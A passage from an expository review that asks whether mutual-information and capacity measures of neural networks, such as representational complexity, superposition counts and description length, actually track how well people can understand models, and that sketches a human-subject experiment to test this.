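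The variation between seeds shows which differences between models are large enough to rank. If model A carries 52 bits on average and model B carries 50, but each varies by 5 bits from seed to seed, the two models are effectively tied.

The way weights are randomised also affects the comparison. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the weights of one layer at a time and left its input unchanged, which isolates the effect of training on that layer. They also recomputed the layer's normalisation, the step that keeps activations in their usual range, so that the scale of the random activations did not distort the comparison. Issitt and colleagues used networks in which every layer was random. That control tests the effect of training on the whole network, but it also changes the input each layer receives.

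It helps to decide in advance what counts as passing. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026), an audit of mutual information estimates in protein language models, includes a test that an estimator passes only if all six comparisons reach a margin of 0.05. The audit also checks whether a difference keeps its sign with other estimators, across three seeds and in a second run.

A ranking that passes is repeatable, but it may still be wrong if both estimators have the same bias. Artificial data with a known amount of information can reveal some of these errors.

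### What to report with the number

A report should give enough detail for readers to tell whether two figures measure the same thing. It should name the quantity, such as I(X;T) or I(Y;Ŷ), and its unit, because the same amount of information is a number about 31% smaller in nats than in bits. It should describe the images and state how many were used and whether the model trained on them. For information about labels, it should also give the number of classes and how common each one is.

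Readers need to know the layer's position and width, the size of the noise relative to the activations, and whether the noise is present when the classifier is in normal use. They also need the interval, the kind of bound, the estimator and its settings, the highest value it can return, and the result of a sample-size check like that of Abdelaleem and colleagues. For counts of activation patterns or ReLU regions, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* proposes giving the occupancy together with the share of regions that contain only one sample.

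With invented numbers, a usable statement might read: "On 10,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, the 512 activations in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18 carried at most 310 ± 12 bits about the image (± standard deviation over five training seeds). For the measurement only, we added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation one tenth of each activation's. We got the upper bound by fitting a density model to half of the images and testing it on the other half. With random weights, the bound was 420 ± 9 bits."

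## Judging whether a capacity bound measures interpretability

An interpretability index must rank models by how well people can predict or explain them, and it must keep that ranking when irrelevant details change. If people study several classifiers for 20 minutes each and then predict their labels for new images, the classifier they predict best should get the best score. It should keep its rank after someone rescales its hidden units, renumbers its labels or picks a different test set, since none of these changes makes the classifier easier or harder to understand.

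Capacity often fails the second requirement because, with fixed noise, it changes when someone rescales the units. Capacity from input to label can't rank deterministic classifiers with the same number of labels, because it is the same for all of them. A bottleneck inside the network with a fixed number of discrete states avoids both problems, so it is the fairest test of the idea.

### Eight states that one can list

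Suppose everything that passes from the image to the prediction goes through three units that can only be on or off. This layer has only eight states, so its capacity is at most 3 bits. The part of the network after the layer, however large, amounts to a table that gives one label for each state. A researcher can list the states, look through the images that produce each one, and set the layer to each state by hand to confirm the label.

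The bound also covers untested images. Two images that put the layer in the same state get the same label, so a watermark or a different background can affect the prediction only by changing the state. Nina, an AI researcher, argues in a forum post that the goal of interpreting a model is stronger guarantees about its behaviour. Testing many inputs can miss the one that triggers harmful behaviour, whereas a compressed, modular description would make important properties easier to check.

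The argument depends on a limit on the number of states, which 3 bits of mutual information don't guarantee. If one state occurs 80% of the time and about 2,700 others share the remaining 20% equally, the layer's entropy is also 3 bits, but a researcher would have to inspect all the states. The capacity of such a layer is up to 11.4 bits, so here capacity better indicates how many states there are to inspect. But a capacity of 3 bits doesn't guarantee a limit either. A Gaussian unit with a signal-to-noise ratio of 63 has a capacity of exactly 3 bits, but its activation can take any value, so there is no list of eight states to inspect.

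Inspecting every state also quickly becomes impractical. At one minute per state, a 3-bit bottleneck takes eight minutes, a 10-bit bottleneck takes 17 hours, and a 20-bit bottleneck takes two years without a break.

### The rule that sets the states

Any network with eight labels has a 3-bit bottleneck, because the predicted label has only eight values. Such networks can still be hard to understand, so having only eight states isn't enough to make a network understandable. The table after the bottleneck is short, but most of the difficulty is in understanding the rule before it, which assigns images to states.

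Coin flips show how complicated such a rule can be. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 256 sequences of eight flips. Apart from the two that always give the same answer, each of these rules has a capacity of exactly 1 bit. Some are simple, such as copying the first flip, or parity, which depends on every flip but can be stated in one sentence. Most have no short description in any language. Listing all of a rule's answers takes 256 bits, and fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description shorter than 246 bits, because there are fewer than 2²⁴⁶ such descriptions. Images allow vastly more rules than eight coin flips do.

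A capacity bound also doesn't identify which bits pass. Suppose two classifiers each use one bit to decide whether a photograph shows a school bus, one from the shape of the vehicle and the other from a large patch of yellow. If the buses are the only yellow objects in the test set, looking through the images that produce each value of the bit won't distinguish the two classifiers. Someone who assumes that the second classifier uses shape won't expect it to label a yellow taxi a school bus.

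A network with high capacity can still be easy to understand. For example, a network could pass all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit unchanged to its last step, which outputs 1 if the average brightness is above a threshold. At 8 bits per pixel, its layers can carry 6,272 bits, but one sentence can describe its rule. An index based on the capacity of hidden layers would rate this network far less interpretable than one with a one-bit bottleneck and a random table of answers.

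Nina's post gives a related example from programming, minified JavaScript, which a tool has shortened by, for instance, removing line breaks and replacing variable names with single letters. The code runs the same and takes fewer bits, but it is much harder to read. Nina therefore asks for modularity (small functions, reusable pieces and sensible names) as well as compression. Compression also requires deciding which signal to keep. Nina thinks researchers have a good idea of the signals they care about, but a commenter called this dubious.

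Nina proposes finding out what information passes through a transformer by treating each block as a channel that reads from and writes to a shared state. The method would approximate the block by a linear map, then find the few directions in the shared state that account for most of the block's output. This would identify which information the block uses, which can't be determined from its capacity alone.

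Capacity limits are more helpful when the inputs already mean something to people, such as the density measurements in Murphy and Bassett's simulated glass.

### Scoring the network

Several newer measures come closer to measuring interpretability than capacity does. Some score the network, others score an explanation of it, and one scores a representation of the data.

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, score how many neurons one has to read together to learn something about the label. They use partial information decomposition, which splits the information that a group of neurons has about the label into pieces according to which neurons reveal it. A piece may be available from one neuron alone, from any of several neurons, or only from several neurons together. Representational complexity is the average number of neurons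 needed, weighted by the size of the pieces:

C = Σ (bits in the piece × fewest neurons that reveal it) / I(Y;T).

It is 1 if single neurons reveal everything, and equals the number of neurons if one has to read all of them to learn anything.

| How the neurons represent the label | Information | C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 labels, one neuron for each | 2 bits | 1 |
| 4 labels, each binary digit stored in two neurons | 2 bits | 1.21 |
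| 16 labels, one binary digit in each of four neurons | 4 bits | 1.67 |
| 2 labels, exclusive-or of two neurons | 1 bit | 1.89 |
| 2 labels, parity of three neurons | 1 bit | 2.83 |

This measure distinguishes cases that capacity cannot. One bit stored in a single neuron has a C of 1, while one bit stored as the exclusive-or of two neurons has a C of 1.89. The second value is below 2, even though neither neuron alone carries any information about the bit, because of the formula Ehrlich and colleagues chose for redundant information. Researchers have proposed several such formulas, and the score depends on which one is used.

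Calculating C exactly is feasible only for layers of up to five neurons, because the number of possible pieces grows from 7,579 for five neurons to more than 7.8 million for six. For larger layers, one can merge neurons into groups of d and compute C for the groups. The true value is between that result and d times that result. For 500 neurons in five groups of 100, a result of 1.2 would mean only that C is between 1.2 and 120.

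Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 networks on MNIST. Each network had three successive layers of five neurons, and each of these neurons could take eight values. Representational complexity fell during training and from each of these layers to the next. In a larger network for CIFAR-10, it ended close to 1 in the last hidden layers. An alternative measure that avoids partial information decomposition did not show the same order between layers.

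A low C means the label is easy to read from the layer, but the rule that produced it may still be obscure. A perfect classifier with one output neuron per label has a C of 1 at its output, however it reaches the answer. Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with randomly assigned labels, which the networks could only memorise. On the training images, C rose to a peak at about epoch 200 and then fell, although there was no general rule to understand.

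The same research group has since used partial information decomposition to train networks. In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025), each neuron receives an ordinary input and a context, such as the correct label. Its training goal specifies how much of its output should come from either one alone, from what they share or from their combination. For classification, a natural goal is to output what the input and the label share. The goal makes clear what each neuron is trained to do, but not necessarily what it responds to after training.

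Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure a different obstacle to reading neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of activation, which is known as superposition. Single neurons then respond to several unrelated things. To count the features, Bereska and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features and the superposition are

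F = 2^H(p) and ψ = F/N,

where N is the number of neurons. With four features whose shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits and F is 3.4. In a layer of two neurons, ψ is 1.7.

F is better understood as a count of features that gives less weight to those with little activation. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the minimum number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. This isn't quite right, because four features that can occur in any combination need four separate directions, even if two of them are weak.

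The measure was tested on 100 small networks that compressed 20 known features into five neurons. Estimates from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the networks' weights. Both calculations used the same entropy formula, so the test shows that the autoencoders recover the features well enough to count them, but not that networks with less superposition are easier to understand.

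The count also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak penalty on active features, the count kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split features into finer ones. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. Their paper also gives two different counts for one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 5,600 effective features in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption.

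Bereska and colleagues provide indirect evidence about interpretability through experiments with adversarial training, which trains networks on deliberately altered images. They cite earlier findings that this training makes features more interpretable and closer to human perception. If less superposition meant more interpretability, this training should consistently lower F. But F as much as doubled in tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Either adversarial training didn't make all these networks more interpretable, or superposition is a poor guide to interpretability.

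### Scoring the explanation

Instead of scoring a network, one can measure the length of an explanation of it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending a layer's activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active feature, the message gives its position in the dictionary and its strength. With L active features, a dictionary of D features and B bits per strength, the length is at most about

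L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

They compared three ways of describing the activations of the language model GPT-2 for one token (a word or part of a word).

| Description | Active features | Dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 features | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ entries | 2,006 |

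Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the third description, but they appear to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding the two as their formula does. The autoencoder still has the shortest message, although reproducing only 93% of the variance in the activations gives it an advantage.

The figures don't include the size of the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, the 25,000 features take about 134 million bits, which is only 0.13 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. Someone trying to understand the model can't spread the bits out this way, because they have to learn what the features mean before they can use the messages. The third description needs a dictionary too large for anyone to write down.

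Description length can still help us choose between explanations. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on MNIST with equal reconstruction error, narrow dictionaries gave small fragments of digits and very wide ones gave almost complete digits. The shortest description used line segments and pen strokes that occur in several digits. Most people would probably find strokes the most natural of the three, but this is a judgement from looking at the pictures.

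Counting only active features can favour worse explanations. Suppose two independent features are each present half the time. A dictionary with one entry per feature averages one active entry and takes 2 bits. Adding a third entry for "both" lowers the average to 0.75, because at most one entry is then active at a time, but the description grows to 2.43 bits when each entry is coded separately. If the features nearly always occur together, the third entry can shorten the description.

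Ayonrinde and colleagues require more than a short explanation. A person must also be able to understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations, a property they call independent additivity. With 25,000 features there are about 312 million pairs, too many for a person to check for interactions. The shortest code could violate this requirement, just as minified JavaScript is short but hard to read. Their score also measures the explanation, not the network, so two autoencoders for the same network can have different scores.

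Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification*, use a second model as the explanation. Their score measures how well a known model A imitates a black-box model B after training on B's predictions (distillation). They leave human understanding out of their definition of interpretability to avoid subjective bias.

In theory, the score depends on how many regions each model divides the input space into. If a model has R regions and chooses among c classes, Agarwal and colleagues define its entropy as the number of ways to assign classes to regions, roughly c^R. This is a count rather than a number of bits. The interpretability of B by A then works out as

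I(A←B) = min(1, H_A/H_B).

With ten classes, a model with five regions gives a model B with ten regions a score of 10⁵/10¹⁰, or 0.00001. Using the logarithm of the count would give 0.5. An exact copy of B gives B a perfect score of 1, although a second copy of a network doesn't help anyone understand it.

The score used in experiments has a different problem. For each image, it is minus the logarithm of the difference between A's highest class probability and A's probability for the class that B predicted. When A and B agree, the difference is zero, so the printed formula gives infinity. The reported scores presumably come from a modified version. Agarwal and colleagues also mention using the entropy of whether the two models agree, but that would give a score of zero if training raised agreement from 10% to 90%, since both rates have an entropy of 0.469 bits.

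In one experiment, B classified photographs of human actions, such as holding an umbrella, and A was the same kind of network trained on cropped versions. The score was higher when the crops contained the person and the object than when they came from the corners, though accuracy was about 70% in each case. In another experiment, a combination of a decision tree, logistic regression and a support vector machine explained a small image classifier better than more complex combinations. This kind of imitation is useful if A is a small decision tree that people can read. The score then measures how faithful the explanation is, while its readability depends on the tree.

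### Scoring the data

Katende (2025), in *Interpretive Efficiency*, scores a representation of the data, such as a reduced version of an image, by the share of the available information about the label that it keeps. In the experiments, the score is

E = I(Z;Y)/I(X;Y),

where Z is the representation. Five axioms define the general measure. The score stays between 0 and 1, never rises with further processing, and doesn't change under reversible changes of coordinates. A representation that can reproduce another must score at least as high, and the estimate must settle down as the sample grows.

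These axioms are reasonable for a measure of information, but they conflict with the first requirement for an interpretability index. Unprocessed pixels get the top score, so no representation can count as more interpretable than the raw image. Shuffling all the pixels in a fixed order is a reversible change of coordinates, so the shuffled image also gets the top score, even though a person could no longer recognise the digit.

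Katende tested three representations of small handwritten digits and three of artificial signals with one of two frequencies.

| Data | Representation | E | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | All 64 pixels | 1.000 | 97.1% |
| Digits | 16 principal components | 0.342 | 95.1% |
| Digits | 16 random combinations of pixels | 0.305 | 85.6% |
| Signals | 20 strongest frequencies | 1.141 | 100.0% |
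| Signals | 32 time points | 0.162 | 51.4% |
| Signals | 16 random combinations of time points | 0.586 | 53.4% |

The score of 1.141 is above the maximum of 1. Katende attributes this to the estimator, a lower bound that can underestimate the information in the raw signals more than it underestimates the information in their frequencies.

The scores for the digits must also be wrong. By Fano's inequality, a representation that allows 95.1% accuracy on ten equally common digits contains at least 2.88 bits of information about the label, which is 87% of the maximum of 3.32. Apart from sampling error, the true score for the principal components is therefore at least 0.87, not 0.342. Katende interprets high accuracy with a low score as a sign of redundancy. More likely, the estimator treats each feature separately and so counts information shared by several of the 64 pixels more than once.

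### Doubts from a research sprint

Even perfect estimates of these quantities might not help people understand a network. After a small experiment, a three-person team in a research sprint under the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth came to doubt that they would. The team wanted to know when two networks "do the same thing" internally, and tried to measure this using the mutual information between the networks' layers.

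The team trained one group of networks to copy the first of five bits and another to give a random but fixed answer for each of the 32 possible inputs. They reasoned that there are many ways to copy a bit but few ways to memorise a table of answers, so the layers of the memorising networks should resemble each other more. They scored the similarity of two layers as their mutual information divided by their joint entropy, and the similarity of two networks as the average score over all pairs of layers.

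The results were messy and hard to interpret, but the final layers of the memorising networks seemed to share slightly more information. The copying networks also seemed able to discard more information about the input. This makes sense because a network that only needs the first of five bits can drop the other four at once, while a network that computes a random table usually has to combine all five before it can drop any. An information measure can therefore sometimes reflect the difficulty of a rule, though it did not for coin-flip classifiers A and B.

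The team's doubts mostly concerned their own experiment. The similarity score was arbitrary and didn't reach its maximum even when they compared a network with itself. They had chosen the tolerance for treating two activations as equal without any theory to guide them, and had not decided in advance how different results would change their minds. They concluded that information-theoretic analysis may not offer much insight into models, but that they may have been doing it wrong.

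A separate forum thread, *What's the right way to think about information theoretic quantities*, raises the more basic objection that every layer of a reversible network has the same mutual information with the input, even if the weights are random. Some layers may still be much easier to read than others.

One commenter in the thread recommends asking "mutual information of what, with what, given what?" For example, two patches of a generated image share a finite and meaningful amount of information if the random numbers that produced the image are unknown. Others suggest choosing a level of precision, or treating the network's weights as uncertain. The original poster came to see binning and added noise as more reasonable, though still somewhat arbitrary. The poster also objected that averaging over possible weights mixes networks that may work in different ways, when the aim is to understand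 one particular network.

These replies help make the quantities well defined, but they don't address whether a lower or higher value makes a network easier for people to understand.

### An experiment with people

The experiments on the five measures described above compare them with known features, accuracy or what the researchers saw in pictures. Testing whether the measures track interpretability requires comparing them with how well people predict the models' behavior.

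A first experiment could separate the effect of capacity from the effect of the labeling rule. It would use artificial images with six visible yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a shape is red or whether it is striped, which gives 64 combinations. Researchers would train 32 classifiers with eight equally common labels, half with a 3-bit bottleneck and half with hidden layers that can carry several hundred bits. In each half, eight classifiers would assign labels by three of the attributes, and the other eight would follow a table that assigns labels to the 64 combinations at random. The labels should be meaningless codes so that participants can't guess them from what the image shows.

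Participants would study each classifier's inputs, labels and hidden layers for 20 minutes. They would then give probabilities for its labels on new images, including combinations they had not seen. Their success can be measured in bits as usable information, with people as the decoders:

H(Ŷ) − the average log loss of people's predictions.

The eight labels have an entropy of 3 bits, so an average loss of 1.2 bits would mean the participants have recovered 1.8 bits. If low capacity makes classifiers understandable, people should do better with the narrow networks under both kinds of rule. If the rule matters more, they should do better with the three-attribute classifiers at both widths.

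Tests that use ordinary photographs need an extra control, because people can predict an accurate classifier's labels just by naming the object. A second group should therefore predict the labels without studying the classifier, and the researchers should subtract its score from the first group's. They should also include many images that the classifiers get wrong.

The researchers would compute capacity and the other measures with fixed settings before collecting any answers. Once the answers were in, they would calculate the rank correlation between each measure and people's scores. With 32 models, a measure unrelated to people's scores would give a correlation beyond ±0.35 about 5% of the time. A useful index should also predict people's scores better than accuracy or the number of parameters does.

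To test the second requirement, the researchers could rescale the hidden units without changing the function the network computes. Participants who see only inputs and labels would get the same information, so any change in how a measure ranks the models would count against that measure.
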